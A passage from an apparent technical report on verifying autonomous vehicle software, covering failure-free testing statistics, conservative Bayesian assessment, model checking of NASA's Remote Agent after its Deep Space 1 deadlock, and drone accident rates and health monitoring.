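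If a system's reliability cannot be calculated from the reliability of its parts, the remaining option is to run the complete system and count its failures. The exponential formula used for hardware also works for software. If a program receives K inputs an hour and each has a small, constant probability p of triggering a failure, the failure rate λ is p × K. The probability of running for t hours without a failure is then exp(−λt).

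Suppose testers want to show that the failure rate is below λ. They have to rule out the possibility that a vehicle with a rate of λ or worse got through the test by luck. To claim confidence C, they need the probability of such luck to be no more than 1 − C:

exp(−λt) = 1 − C

t = −ln(1 − C)/λ

To demonstrate an average interval between failures with 95% confidence, a test must run without failure for about three times that interval, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. Demonstrating a rate of 1 failure in 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 failure-free hours, or 3.4 years of continuous running by ten vehicles. A single failure during the test raises the requirement to about 474,000 hours.

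A vehicle passes the test if it completes 300,000 hours without a failure. The test's 95% confidence means that a vehicle whose true failure rate is exactly 1 in 100,000 hours has a 5% chance of passing. More reliable vehicles can also fail the test. One with half that failure rate has only a 22% chance of passing, and one with a tenth of it has a 74% chance. Developers therefore need a vehicle much more reliable than they hope to prove to have a good chance of passing.

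Civil airliners have a far stricter target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting this target would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Demonstrating the target would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or some 34,000 years with ten vehicles running continuously. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered a similar requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. Even with 10,000 copies on test, they would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

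### Why debugging does not shorten the wait

Developers normally repair software when it fails, and reliability growth models use the lengthening intervals between failures to predict how reliable the repaired program will be. Littlewood and Strigini applied such a model to failure data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total test time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing first finds the faults that cause frequent failures, so each later repair brings a smaller improvement. They cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

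Butler and Finelli extended the trend for six experimental programs to their one-in-a-billion requirement. Even if the trend held that far, finding the last necessary fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

A developer's good record does not provide the missing evidence either. If someone starts with no opinion about a development method and sees it succeed on all n projects, the estimated probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92%, which is far too low to support a claim about billions of hours. The calculation also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones.

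Regulators responded in different ways. Civil aviation guidance of the time set no numerical limit for software errors because its drafters did not trust the available methods of estimating them. They asked for good development practice and documentation instead. British nuclear guidance allowed numerical claims, but none better than a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per demand for safety-critical software. In 2000, Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* still described the reliability levels that anyone could justify scientifically as relatively modest. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the 2010 edition of the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

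### What an update or an enemy does to the evidence

The test-time formula assumes that the software stays the same. Suppose ten vehicles run continuously and their developer updates the software every month. Each version accumulates about 7,300 hours. If only those hours count, a month without failures supports a claim of no more than one failure in about 2,400 hours, which is roughly 40 times the target rate of one in 100,000. The vehicles could run for decades without accumulating enough hours on any one version to show that it meets the target.

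Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to rule out a new and worse fault in an updated program except by running the new version for a long time. Hours run on the earlier version could not replace this testing, even though most updates change only a small part of a program. A vehicle that learns on board changes its software without an update, and Finn and Scheding warn that such learning would make any certification obsolete.

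The formula also assumes that test conditions match those in use. Suppose a ground vehicle's software mistakes one unusual pattern of markings for open road, and the pattern turns up by chance once in 10 million hours. The vehicle would have a 97% chance of completing 300,000 hours of testing without meeting it, and the claim of fewer than one failure in 100,000 hours would be correct. But an enemy who discovered the pattern could paint it on any road. The failure rate would then depend on the enemy's efforts, which the tests did not measure.

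Even in friendly conditions, hours of testing can provide less evidence than they appear to. Ten vehicles that follow the same route in the same weather give their software much the same inputs, so their hours are not ten independent samples. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites earlier results in which small departures from independence between test outcomes significantly changed the conclusions.

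### How much earlier evidence can save

Assessors usually start with some evidence. They may know the design, the results of earlier tests and how similar systems performed. Bayesian statistics expresses this knowledge as a prior, a set of probabilities for different failure rates, and updates it with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini used this method to show how little a test can add. For an observer who starts with no opinion, a system that has run t₀ hours without failure has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of running another t hours without failure. A thousand failure-free hours therefore give an even chance of another thousand. An observer who needs an even chance of a million failure-free hours, but can test for only 1,000, must be almost that confident in the system before the test begins.

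Few people can justify a probability for every possible failure rate, and a convenient guess may be too optimistic without anyone noticing. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor can state much less, such as a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious engineering goal ε. The assessor then uses the prior that is least favourable to the claim among all those that fit this statement. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) developed a version for driverless cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*.

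When the test has no failures, the worst prior puts probability θ on the goal ε and the rest just above the claimed limit λ. Each failure-free hour shifts the odds towards the goal, and they reach the required confidence after

t = ln[C(1 − θ)/((1 − C)θ)]/(λ − ε).

With 90% prior confidence that the true rate is 100 times better than the limit, the test needs about a quarter of the usual time:

| Failure rate to rule out, per hour | Failure-free hours, no prior | Failure-free hours, strong prior | Ten vehicles, strong prior |
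|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 750 | 3 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 75,000 | 10 months |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 7.5 million | 86 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 750 million | 8,600 years |

The saving is this large because the test only has to raise confidence from 90% to 95%. Zhao and colleagues found the same proportion for cars. A conventional analysis needs 275 million miles without a fatality to show that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, while an analysis using the strong prior needs 69 million. With only 10% prior confidence, the requirement rises to 476 million miles.

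The prior also needs evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this evidence could come from a simple safety subsystem, separate from the learned software, which engineers can check by established methods, including formal verification. That may support 90% confidence in a modest goal. But for the bottom row of the table, the assessor would need, before the test began, 90% confidence in a rate of one failure in 100 billion hours, and it is hard to see what records could justify that. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) acknowledges that the method does not solve every problem of ultra-high reliability.

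Conservative methods can also reuse some evidence after a software update. Zhao and colleagues considered a car that had already driven the required 69 million miles. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one, the new version needs no further miles. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million. The last figure exceeds the original requirement because the calculation assumes only an 80% chance that the new version is at least as good as the old one, and gives it no strong prior of its own. Past testing is therefore valuable only if the developer has very good grounds for believing that the update did no harm.

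A change of surroundings has a similar effect. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that moves from winter to summer driving with the same software. It assumes 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter. In that case, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. This reasoning suits a change of season much better than a war, because an enemy who adapts tries to make the new conditions worse.

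These calculations also need detailed records. A safety monitor can err by intervening when it should not or by failing to intervene when it should, and a log that records only that the monitor was wrong does not show which error occurred. Salako and Muhammad (2026) show in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

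### What simulation can and cannot add

Simulation can supply far more test hours than real vehicles can. By 2020 the driverless car company Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles autonomously on roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. A thousand computers, each running a simulated vehicle at 100 times normal speed, would complete 3 billion hours in 3.4 years.

Butler and Finelli were sceptical of accelerated testing in 1993. A flight control program typically handles ten or more inputs a second, so the number of inputs to test is enormous, and computers then could not run such programs much faster than real time. They calculated that if each test took a tenth of a second, a system with one input a day could meet their requirement after 1.3 years of testing, but real-time control systems receive inputs far more often than that. Somebody also has to decide whether each output was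 correct, which can take longer than producing it.

Cheaper computing has weakened the objection about speed, but the simulator must still match the world. If it leaves out a kind of radio interference that causes one failure in a million hours, 3 billion simulated hours will not reveal it. Only real operation or a separate test can expose the omission. Simulation can therefore support a claim of one failure in a billion hours only if someone can show that everything missing from the simulator causes failures less often than that, which again requires demonstrating a very low failure rate.

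Importance sampling saves simulation time by concentrating on rare, dangerous situations and then correcting for their rarity. Suppose an aircraft meets ice with a failed airspeed sensor on 1 mission in 100,000, and its software then causes a crash one time in ten. Ordinary simulation would need a million missions, on average, to produce one such crash. Testers who simulate only that combination would see a crash about every ten runs, and could multiply that rate by 1 in 100,000 to estimate how often the combination causes a crash over all missions.

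In this invented case, the method cuts the number of runs by a factor of 100,000. The reduction varies greatly between problems. The estimate is only as accurate as the figure for how often the combination occurs, and it omits dangers the testers did not think to sample. Salako and Muhammad note that methods of this kind typically need validated simulation models or equally detailed information.

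### Lower targets for vehicles with no one aboard

When an uncrewed vehicle crashes, nobody aboard dies, so its owner may accept a higher failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini observe that military systems often already have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because the advanced technology that protects them from an enemy also makes them more prone to faults. Each tenfold increase in the allowed failure rate cuts the test time tenfold, which is a bigger saving than the strong prior in the table gives. If the target were one failure in 1,000 hours, ten vehicles could finish the test in under two weeks, even without a prior.

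The target for losing the vehicle can be less strict than the target for harming people. If a drone crashes once in 100,000 hours, and flies where only one crash in 1,000 would hurt anyone, it injures people about once in 100 million hours. Testers could demonstrate the crash rate in a few years and estimate the chance that a crash hurts someone from maps and population data. But this works only while the drone stays over empty ground, and a navigation error could both put it over a town and make it crash.

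Weapons need a separate safety target. A drone that attacks the wrong people may return to base undamaged, so the crash rate does not indicate how often such attacks will happen.

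## Checking onboard planners and self-diagnosis, 1997 to 2010

Testers learn little about how a program goes wrong by counting its failures over thousands of hours. Engineers can also examine the program and search for ways it could fail. NASA researchers tried this in 1997 on part of the Remote Agent, software that would plan a spacecraft's activities, carry them out and diagnose faults without help from the ground. In May 1999 the Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1, a NASA probe launched to test new technology. Within a day the software stopped working because of the same kind of error that the researchers had already found in another part of it.

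### A planner, an executive and a diagnosis engine

Operators normally send a spacecraft a list of commands with a time for each, but the Remote Agent worked from goals. Its goals for the flight were to spend an hour a day working out the spacecraft's position from pictures of asteroids, and to run the ion engine for at most 12 hours (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000, *Remote Agent Experiment*). Three programs turned these goals into action.

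The planner chose and scheduled the tasks. It followed rules about the spacecraft, such as that the camera must point at an asteroid to photograph it, or that thrusting requires 2,416 watts. It added tasks one by one, and when it could not satisfy all the rules, it went back and changed an earlier choice. It took 50 to 90 minutes to produce a plan. *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) points out that nobody could step in between planning and execution.

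The executive broke each task into commands, sent them and checked that they took effect. The diagnosis engine, Livingstone, tracked which parts were working. When a part failed, the executive requested a remedy from Livingstone, such as resetting a device. If no remedy worked, the executive put the spacecraft into a standby state and had the planner make a new plan that did not use the part.

### How Livingstone identified a failed part

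Model-based diagnosis compares the hardware's expected behaviour with sensor readings. Livingstone's model listed the possible states of each part and the behaviour expected in each state. Lindsey and Pecheur, in *Simulation-Based Verification of Autonomous Controllers via Livingstone PathFinder*, give the example of a valve that can be working, stuck open or stuck closed. A working valve opens and closes on command, while a stuck one does not move.

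Suppose such a valve controls the fuel supply to an engine, and a sensor measures the flow beyond it. The computer commands the valve to open, but the sensor detects no flow. At least one part must have failed, and Livingstone looks for the most probable explanation. A valve stuck closed or a failed sensor would explain the reading, but a valve stuck open would not. If a valve sticks closed once in 1,000 operations and a sensor fails once in 10,000, a stuck valve is ten times as likely as a failed sensor, and the chance of both at once is 1 in 10 million.

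Another sensor can change the diagnosis. If a pressure gauge beyond the valve shows that fuel has arrived, a stuck valve can explain the readings only if the gauge has also failed, and the chance of both is again 1 in 10 million. A failed flow sensor alone would explain both readings and is now 1,000 times as likely as that combination. Threshold alarms on each sensor would have reported only that the flow was too low.

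Livingstone's model was qualitative, using terms such as "flow" and "no flow" rather than litres per second. This made the model easier to write and tolerant of small variations in the hardware. But a valve that delivered slightly too little fuel could appear healthy, which is one reason other systems compare numerical predictions with measurements. The model also gave each part an "unknown" state consistent with any behaviour, so Livingstone could diagnose a part as failed even if nobody had foreseen that kind of failure.

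Some faults produce no contradiction for a long time. A valve stuck closed, for example, looks normal until somebody tries to open it. In other cases the evidence fits two explanations, but the system may not need to distinguish them. The experiment simulated a fault in which one of two thruster valves was stuck closed. Livingstone could not identify which valve it was, but changing how the spacecraft controlled its attitude would work in either case.

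### Searching every state of a program

The executive ran many tasks at once, and its computer switched between them. Two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 orders, and three such tasks in about 5.6 trillion. An error may appear in only a few of these orders, and testers normally cannot control which one the computer follows.

Model checking covers every order in which the tasks' steps can run. A model checker treats a program as a set of states, each of which records how far every task has got and the value of every variable. It starts from the initial state and follows every possible next step, dropping a path when it reaches a state it has already visited. Many orders pass through the same states, which makes the search manageable. Three ten-step tasks have only 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331 combinations of positions, though the variables multiply that number. If the checker reaches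 a state that breaks a required property, it prints the steps that led there. If it runs out of new states first, the property holds for the whole model.

*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* describes how Havelund, Lowry and colleagues applied a model checker called SPIN in 1997 to the part of the executive that managed locks. A task that needed the camera on, for example, would lock it on so that no other task could turn it off. The researchers rewrote about 3,000 lines of the program as 500 lines in SPIN's language, leaving out details that seemed irrelevant and limiting the number of tasks. The rewriting took about 12 person-weeks and the checking about one week. A typical search covered between 3,000 and 200,000 states and took no more than 20 seconds.

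SPIN checked whether every task released its locks before it ended, and whether tasks that relied on a locked device would stop if the device changed state unexpectedly. It found five errors. Four broke one of these properties, and the fifth only made the program run some code twice. In one case, an interruption could end a task just before it released a lock.

Another error affected a background program that watched for changes in the devices. It slept when there was nothing to do, and a counter recorded each change so that it would not miss one while it was busy. It could still miss one in the following way:

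1. The watcher checks the counter and finds no new changes.
2. A device fails, and the counter goes up.
3. The watcher goes to sleep, unaware of the failure.

The researchers suggested putting the check and the sleep in a critical section, a single step that nothing can interrupt. The executive's developers agreed that testing would probably not have found these errors. *Model Checking Programs* classifies them as programming mistakes rather than design errors, so a design review would probably have missed them too.

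### The deadlock in flight

The Remote Agent took over Deep Space 1 on the morning of 17 May 1999. Its planner soon began changing its earlier choices far more often than it had in a rehearsal the day before. Its plan was correct, but the engineers later discovered that the list of asteroids on board differed from the one on the ground, so the planner had been solving a slightly different problem.

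The ion engine should have stopped by seven o'clock on Tuesday morning, but it was still running. Two tasks in the executive were deadlocked, each waiting for a signal from the other. One had checked for new signals and found none, but a signal had then arrived just before the task went to sleep. Two years earlier, SPIN had found the same mistake in the watcher, a different part of the executive.

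The programmers had written the faulty code after the 1997 check ended, and nobody had run a model checker on it. Havelund and colleagues explain that they had aimed to evaluate the technique, and had neither the task nor the resources to check the whole executive. The error had not shown up in thousands of runs on the ground or in more than 300 hours of system-level testing. By the formula for failure-free testing, 300 hours rule out only failure rates above about one in 100 hours, and a system with that rate has an 18% chance of failing in its first 20 hours. The timing of events in flight also differed from that in the tests.

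The engineers quickly wrote a correction, but the mission's managers decided not to send it because it had not been tested enough. They judged that the deadlock was unlikely to recur in a short run, and on Friday the Remote Agent completed a new six-hour scenario with the original code. During that run, a sensor message went missing between the spacecraft's ordinary software and the Remote Agent, so Livingstone misestimated the engine's state, but the error proved harmless.

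JPL, the NASA laboratory that ran the mission, reports that the Remote Agent responded correctly to all four simulated faults. Engineers simulated them by feeding it false readings, and had modelled only the kinds of fault the experiment needed. The tests therefore provide little evidence of how Livingstone would have handled a fault its developers had not expected. The week's two unplanned problems, the deadlock and the lost message, arose in software, whereas Livingstone's model described hardware.

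After the deadlock, Havelund's group tried to find the error without being told where it was. Some of them began reading the executive's code on Friday afternoon and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. Others modelled those lines in Java, and by Sunday morning Java PathFinder, a tool that translates Java programs for the SPIN model checker, had led them to the deadlock. The model checker was only partly responsible for the result, because the group knew that the problem involved communication between the planner and the executive, and several members recognised the pattern from 1997.

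People also had to make the problem small enough to search. *JAVA Model Checking*, a set of slides on the tool, puts the number of states in a translation of the faulty code at about 10^60, far too many to visit. After the researchers simplified it, the tool found the deadlock within 15 seconds. But simplification can introduce errors. The weekend model's counter reset to zero after every third signal, so three signals in quick succession would look like none. A model checker could then report a deadlock that the real program, with its ordinary counter, would avoid. Leaving out a detail can also hide a real error, and Havelund and colleagues had not proved that their 1997 simplifications preserved every error.

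### Running the real software in a simulated world

Simulation-based verification tests the real program instead of a simplified model of it. Engineers connect the control software to a simulator and run it through many combinations of commands and faults. Unlike in ordinary simulation, the test tool can also save the state of the software and the simulated world, return to it later and try a different next step.

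Lindsey and Pecheur built a tool of this kind, Livingstone PathFinder, to test Livingstone. The user writes a script that specifies which commands and faults may occur. The tool sends the commands to both Livingstone and the simulator, but injects the faults only into the simulator, so Livingstone has to infer them from the sensor readings. After each step, the tool compares Livingstone's diagnosis with the simulator's actual state.

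In one of their examples, three commands run in sequence, and one of three possible faults occurs before, between or after them. This gives 12 possible sequences of four steps each. Running each from the beginning would take 48 steps. Returning to saved states cuts this to 33, because sequences that begin the same way share their first steps.

The script keeps the work manageable but limits coverage. Lindsey and Pecheur tried the tool on a model of the fuel and oxidiser supply for the X-34, an experimental space vehicle. The model had about 10^55 states, so any practical script could reach only a minute fraction. Model checkers can sometimes cover such a model in full, because they can represent huge sets of states as logical formulas instead of visiting them one at a time. Pecheur and Simmons applied this approach to Livingstone's models, using software that translated them automatically,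 which avoided weeks of rewriting by hand.

However, Livingstone could make a wrong diagnosis even with a perfect model, because it limited its search for explanations in order to respond quickly and could miss the right one. Engineers can expose such a mistake by running the real program, but not by checking only the model. Lindsey and Pecheur acknowledge that running the program is significantly slower than model checking a simplified version of it, but engineers do not have to write that version or work out whether each reported error exists only in it.

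Testers still have to decide which errors matter. A strict comparison reports an error whenever Livingstone misses a stuck valve, even if the valve has not yet had to move. Lindsey and Pecheur found that such cases produced a large share of the error reports. They added a looser test, which accepts a diagnosis if every fault in it is really present. This removes the unwanted reports, but a diagnosis of "no faults" always passes, so the test cannot show that Livingstone has missed a dangerous fault.

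A more basic limitation is that the tool normally uses the same model for Livingstone and the simulator. If a valve is wrongly modeled as closing when it loses power, the simulated valve will close, Livingstone will predict that it closes, and the tool will find no error. Users can supply a different model for the simulator, but both models may contain the same mistake, as can happen with separately written programs.

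### Verifying one function at a time

The software of a complete autonomous vehicle is too large for either method to cover in full, so Finn and Scheding propose dividing it into functions and deciding what each one needs. In *Autonomy software verification and validation might not be as hard as it seems*, Gat (2004) argues that many of the difficulties of checking autonomy software also exist in traditional spacecraft software and respond to the same methods. Gat had developed the language used to write much of the Remote Agent's executive.

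Finn and Scheding write that a planner may waste resources, find no plan, or produce one that the vehicle cannot carry out, but that the worst outcome is a plan that endangers people or the vehicle. To prevent that, they argue, engineers need to verify only the evaluation function, which scores each possible plan and should reject any that breaks a safety limit. If this function is correct, it would reject an unsafe plan no matter how the planner found it. It is also much easier to check than the whole planner, because it is likely to consist of formulas based on well-known physical laws.

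The argument is sound only if the planner's information about the world is accurate. Suppose a 12-tonne robotic truck has a rule never to cross a bridge rated below 15 tonnes. Its map rates a bridge at 20 tonnes, but a flood has since weakened the bridge to 10. The evaluation function applies the rule correctly and approves the route, and the bridge collapses. Finn and Scheding note in their discussion of planning that a planner solves only an approximation of the real problem, but they do not apply this caution to their claim about safety.

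The Remote Agent had problems of this kind. The planner's testers assumed that the spacecraft would take at most 20 minutes to turn, but some turns took more than an hour. An evaluation function that relied on the 20-minute limit could accept a plan in which the engine started while the spacecraft was still turning. The lost sensor message could have had a similar effect, since a planner that starts from the wrong state may accept commands that are unsafe in the spacecraft's actual state.

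Safety margins help when engineers know roughly how large the errors can be. Engineers could program the truck to cross only bridges rated for at least twice its weight, which would have kept it off the weakened bridge. But a margin on the rating doesn't help if the bridge is gone, so the truck also needs sensors that can detect a missing bridge in time to stop.

A safe plan also has to be carried out. On Deep Space 1, the plan correctly included stopping the engine, but the executive failed to stop it. Verifying the evaluation function would not have prevented that. Having no plan can also be harmful, although Finn and Scheding treat it as a simple fault that the vehicle can detect and recover from. Deep Space 1 could wait in standby for more than an hour while its planner worked, but an aircraft low on fuel can't wait and needs a safe action prepared in advance.

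For navigation software, Finn and Scheding suggest grouping states that are equivalent for the property of interest and testing examples from each group. The Remote Agent's engineers took a similar approach to choosing test times, because a fault could force the planner to make a new plan at any of the 172,800 seconds in the two-day scenario. They identified 25 moments at which the structure of the plan would change, and ran 88 tests at, near or between them. They found two new errors and calculated that the planner would fail to find a plan at around 860 of the possible times, or about 0.5%. They prepared backup procedures for those cases.

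This worked because the engineers understood the planner well enough to know where its behaviour would change. An earlier set of automatically generated tests had covered combinations of only two values at a time, so it could not reliably expose a failure that depended on three. If three settings can each take ten values, 100 well-chosen tests can include every pair but leave out 900 of the 1,000 complete combinations. Grouping is harder for a vehicle's navigation. Two scenes with the same obstacle at the same distance are equivalent only if differences in light, dust and background do not affect what the software detects, and engineers would have to test whether they do.

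Finn and Scheding accept that parts of the software will fail, but they require the executive to always recognise a failure so that it can switch to a fallback. The Remote Agent's executive could recognise failed hardware but not its own deadlock. Its components regularly sent signals to show that they were running, and the telemetry looked healthy apart from the missing engine command. People on the ground noticed the problem and ended the run, which they could do with a single command. The spacecraft's conventional fault protection could also have shut the Remote Agent down if a fault had become serious enough.

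A vehicle without such supervision needs a monitor that checks progress, not just whether the software is running. On Deep Space 1, a separate program with its own clock could have checked whether the engine had stopped when it was due to. Such a program could be small enough for a model checker to search completely. But it would need its own source of information about the engine, because otherwise a lost message could cause the same error in both the monitor and the executive.

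## Drone losses and health monitoring without a crew, from 2001

Deep Space 1 survived its software faults because it could wait while people worked out what had gone wrong, but military drones seldom have that time. US forces began flying drones in large numbers over Afghanistan in 2001, and accident records soon showed that they crashed often.

The US military calls its worst accidents Class A mishaps. They kill or permanently disable someone, destroy an aircraft or cause more than $2.5 million of damage, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force's costliest accidents, maintainer injuries rose in 2023* (2024). The cost threshold was lower in the early 2000s. The Pentagon's *UAV Reliability Study* (2003) reported 32 Class A mishaps per 100,000 flight hours for the Predator, 55 for the Army's Hunter reconnaissance drone and 334 for the Pioneer, a smaller drone that the Navy and Marine Corps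 used. The Pioneer's rate is about one serious accident every 300 hours, or a 1.7% chance on each five-hour flight.

The study concluded that drones had to improve tenfold to a hundredfold to match crewed aircraft. A Canadian government analysis that quotes this conclusion found that Canada's Sperwer drones in Afghanistan had an accident rate comparable to the Pioneer's.

### What caused the losses

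The Pentagon study attributed 37% of failures to propulsion, 26% to flight control, 17% to human error, 11% to communications and 9% to miscellaneous causes. Propulsion, flight control and communications together account for 74%, so equipment monitoring could in principle help with most failures. In practice the share would be smaller, because many parts fail without warning.

The share of accidents attributed to people depends on how analysts count causes. Adams (2005) reports that other studies put it at 34% to 51%, and that an Air Force study found human factors in 133 of 221 military drone accidents (60%) between 1994 and 2003. If an engine fails and the pilot then misjudges the landing, an analyst who records only the main cause may list the accident as mechanical, while one who records every contributing factor would also list human error.

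Cheap parts and haste also contributed. Dyke Weatherington, a Pentagon official, told Norris that in trying to make drones less expensive "we have cut corners and that has reduced reliability". Peck reports in *Pentagon unhappy about drone aircraft reliability* that rushed deployments were blamed for rising mishap rates.

### How far the rates have fallen

Accident rates fell sharply over the following decade. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft, Safer Every Day* reports 13 Class A mishaps among Air Force drones in fiscal 2011, or 3.8 per 100,000 hours, after the Predator's annual flying hours had tripled in four years. An Air Force safety engineer attributed the improvement to redesign. The table adds figures for 2021 from Air Force Times' *Deadly aircraft accidents declined in 2021, Air Force says* (2022) and for 2016 and 2023 from a later article from the same outlet.

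| Class A mishaps per 100,000 flight hours | Uncrewed | Crewed |
|---|---|---|
| Predator, 2003 study | 32 | – |
| Air Force, fiscal 2011 | 3.8 | – |
| Air Force, fiscal 2016 | 3.58 | – |
| Air Force, fiscal 2021 | 1.96 | 0.94 |
| Air Force, fiscal 2023 | 2.91 | 1.18 |

The 2023 rate for drones was about one-eleventh of the early Predator's, but still two and a half times the rate for crewed aircraft. Because drones have few accidents each year, chance alone can noticeably change the annual rate. A fleet that averages 13 mishaps a year could easily have 9 in one year and 17 in another, so the rise between 2021 and 2023 is weak evidence that drones became less safe.

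Newer official figures combine drones with other aircraft. Naval Safety Command (2026) counted 14 Navy Class A aviation mishaps between October 2025 and 25 August 2026. Two involved uncrewed aircraft, but the command gives a single rate of 2.12 for all 14. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents* reports that the Air Force's overall rate up to late May 2026 was the lowest of the decade. Mishap rates leave out aircraft that an enemy shoots down. They also leave out most small-drone mishaps, because small drones are usually too cheap to reach the damage threshold.

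Propulsion failures still destroy large drones. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Lost $13M Drone in Mediterranean After Propeller Fell Off* (2025) describes the loss of a Reaper that investigators linked to a retaining ring with a history of excessive wear. According to *A $13 Million Military Drone Was Lost in the Mediterranean Sea* (2025), the aircraft was about halfway to the 3,000 flight hours at which maintainers would have replaced the ring. The investigators could not confirm the cause because the wreckage was unrecoverable. If the ring did wear out early, measuring its wear might have prevented a loss that a fixed replacement schedule could not.

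### What a monitor must do without a crew

A helicopter's HUMS relies on people to download the data, rule out a bad sensor and decide what to inspect. An uncrewed vehicle may have to do the equivalent while moving. Finn and Scheding expect its HUMS to detect abnormal behaviour, isolate the cause, rank its seriousness, and report it to operators in time for them to act. The system should also propose a response that the vehicle can complete in the time available, and ideally limit the damage itself.

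The vehicle has to do most of this processing on board because its radio or sonar link has limited capacity. An underwater vehicle with 18 accelerometers, as many as the helicopter G-REDL had, would produce about 5.8 million bits a second if each accelerometer took 20,000 two-byte readings a second. Finn and Scheding put the capacity of the best underwater links of their time at around 10,000 bits a second, so one second of vibration data would take almost ten minutes to send. A short message with the damaged bearing's name and estimated remaining life would take a fraction of a second.

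How a fault ranks depends on the value of the vehicle and its mission as well as the state of the part. Suppose losing an aircraft would cost $20 million and abandoning its mission would cost $500,000. Turning back then makes sense if it removes a more than 2.5% risk of loss, even if the alarm is probably false. For a $100,000 drone on the same mission, turning back would cost more than losing the drone, so it should carry on unless a crash could hurt someone. *Integrated Vehicle Health Management and Unmanned Aviation* lists false alarms as a pitfall of health monitoring on drones, and they matter most when each one ends a valuable mission.

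The Reaper that lost its engine in August 2025 performed only some of these tasks. According to the U.S. Air Force report, its engine controller detected a mismatch between two speed sensors and switched to a backup mode within seconds. The investigators later concluded that the chafed wire in the fuel control unit had probably sent a voltage to the fuel shutoff valve and closed it. The recorded faults pointed to a speed sensor, not the valve, and the engine could not restart while the valve stayed shut.

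The aircraft's fuel flow reading jumped from 163 to 280 pounds an hour just as the engine's torque dropped to zero, although more fuel should produce more torque. General Atomics, the manufacturer, later reproduced the spike in its laboratory by closing the valve suddenly. A correct diagnosis from this spike during the flight might not have reopened the valve, but it could have let the crew stop trying to restart the engine sooner and spend longer choosing a landing site.

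### Checking a sensor against a model

Aircraft designers often fit three sensors to measure one quantity so that two can outvote a faulty third. Analytical redundancy replaces some of that spare hardware with calculation. A mathematical model predicts a sensor's reading from the commands sent to the vehicle and the readings of other sensors, and the computer tests the difference between the predicted and actual readings. Finn and Scheding note that this avoids the cost and weight of duplicate parts. Unlike Livingstone's qualitative model, a numerical model can reveal a part that works but not as well as it should.

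Consider an aircraft's elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that pitches the nose up or down. The computer commands it to move, and a model of its actuator predicts an angle of 5.0 degrees. The sensor measures 3.2 degrees. Engineers call the difference between the measured and predicted values the residual:

r = 3.2 − 5.0 = −1.8 degrees

When everything is working, sensor noise scatters the residuals around zero. If their standard deviation is 0.5 degrees, this residual is 1.8/0.5 = 3.6 standard deviations from zero.

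An alarm set at three standard deviations would catch it, but would also give about 97 false alarms an hour. With normally distributed noise, 0.27% of healthy readings fall outside that limit, and a computer that takes 10 samples a second performs 36,000 tests an hour.

The usual remedy is to require persistence, as the EC225's alert rule did. If the alarm needs three readings in a row outside the limit, any given set of three healthy readings has a chance of 0.0027 cubed, or about 2 in 100 million, of triggering it. That gives one false alarm in roughly 1,400 hours. The delay is small for a large fault. If the elevator stays 1.8 degrees short, each reading has a 73% chance of crossing the limit, and the alarm triggers after about 0.6 seconds on average.

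These figures assume that the error in each reading is independent of the others, which is often untrue in flight. A gust might push the elevator away from its predicted position for a whole second and affect ten readings. In the extreme case where the error changes only once a second, there are 3,600 independent tests an hour and about 10 false alarms, and requiring three readings in a row would remove none of them. Engineers therefore need to measure how long disturbances last in real flights and make the alarm wait longer than that.

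Requiring three readings in a row over the limit also makes small faults hard to detect. If the elevator stops only half a degree short, about 2% of readings cross the limit, and three in a row would take more than two hours on average. Averaging works better for small faults. The average of 100 readings, which take ten seconds to collect, has a standard deviation of only 0.05 degrees if their errors are independent, so a half-degree shift stands out.

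The model's own errors also matter. If its predictions had a standard deviation of 1.0 degree, the combined standard deviation would be √(0.5² + 1.0²) = 1.12 degrees. The original residual would then be only 1.6 standard deviations from zero and would raise no alarm. Where the physics is hard to write down, Finn and Scheding suggest learning the model from simulations and then from trials and operations. A model learned this way may predict poorly in conditions its data did not include.

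### Finding the part that failed

The residual shows that the elevator sensor and the model disagree, but either the actuator or the sensor could be at fault. A second residual can distinguish the two faults. It could be the difference between the pitch rate that another model predicts from the command and the pitch rate that a gyroscope measures.

| Fault | Elevator angle residual | Pitch rate residual |
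|---|---|---|
| Actuator stops short | Large | Large |
| Elevator sensor reads wrongly | Large | Normal |
| Gyroscope reads wrongly | Normal | Large |

If the sensor is wrong, the computer can ignore it and fly on, but if the actuator is stopping short, the aircraft has less control than the computer assumes and may need to fly more gently and land soon.

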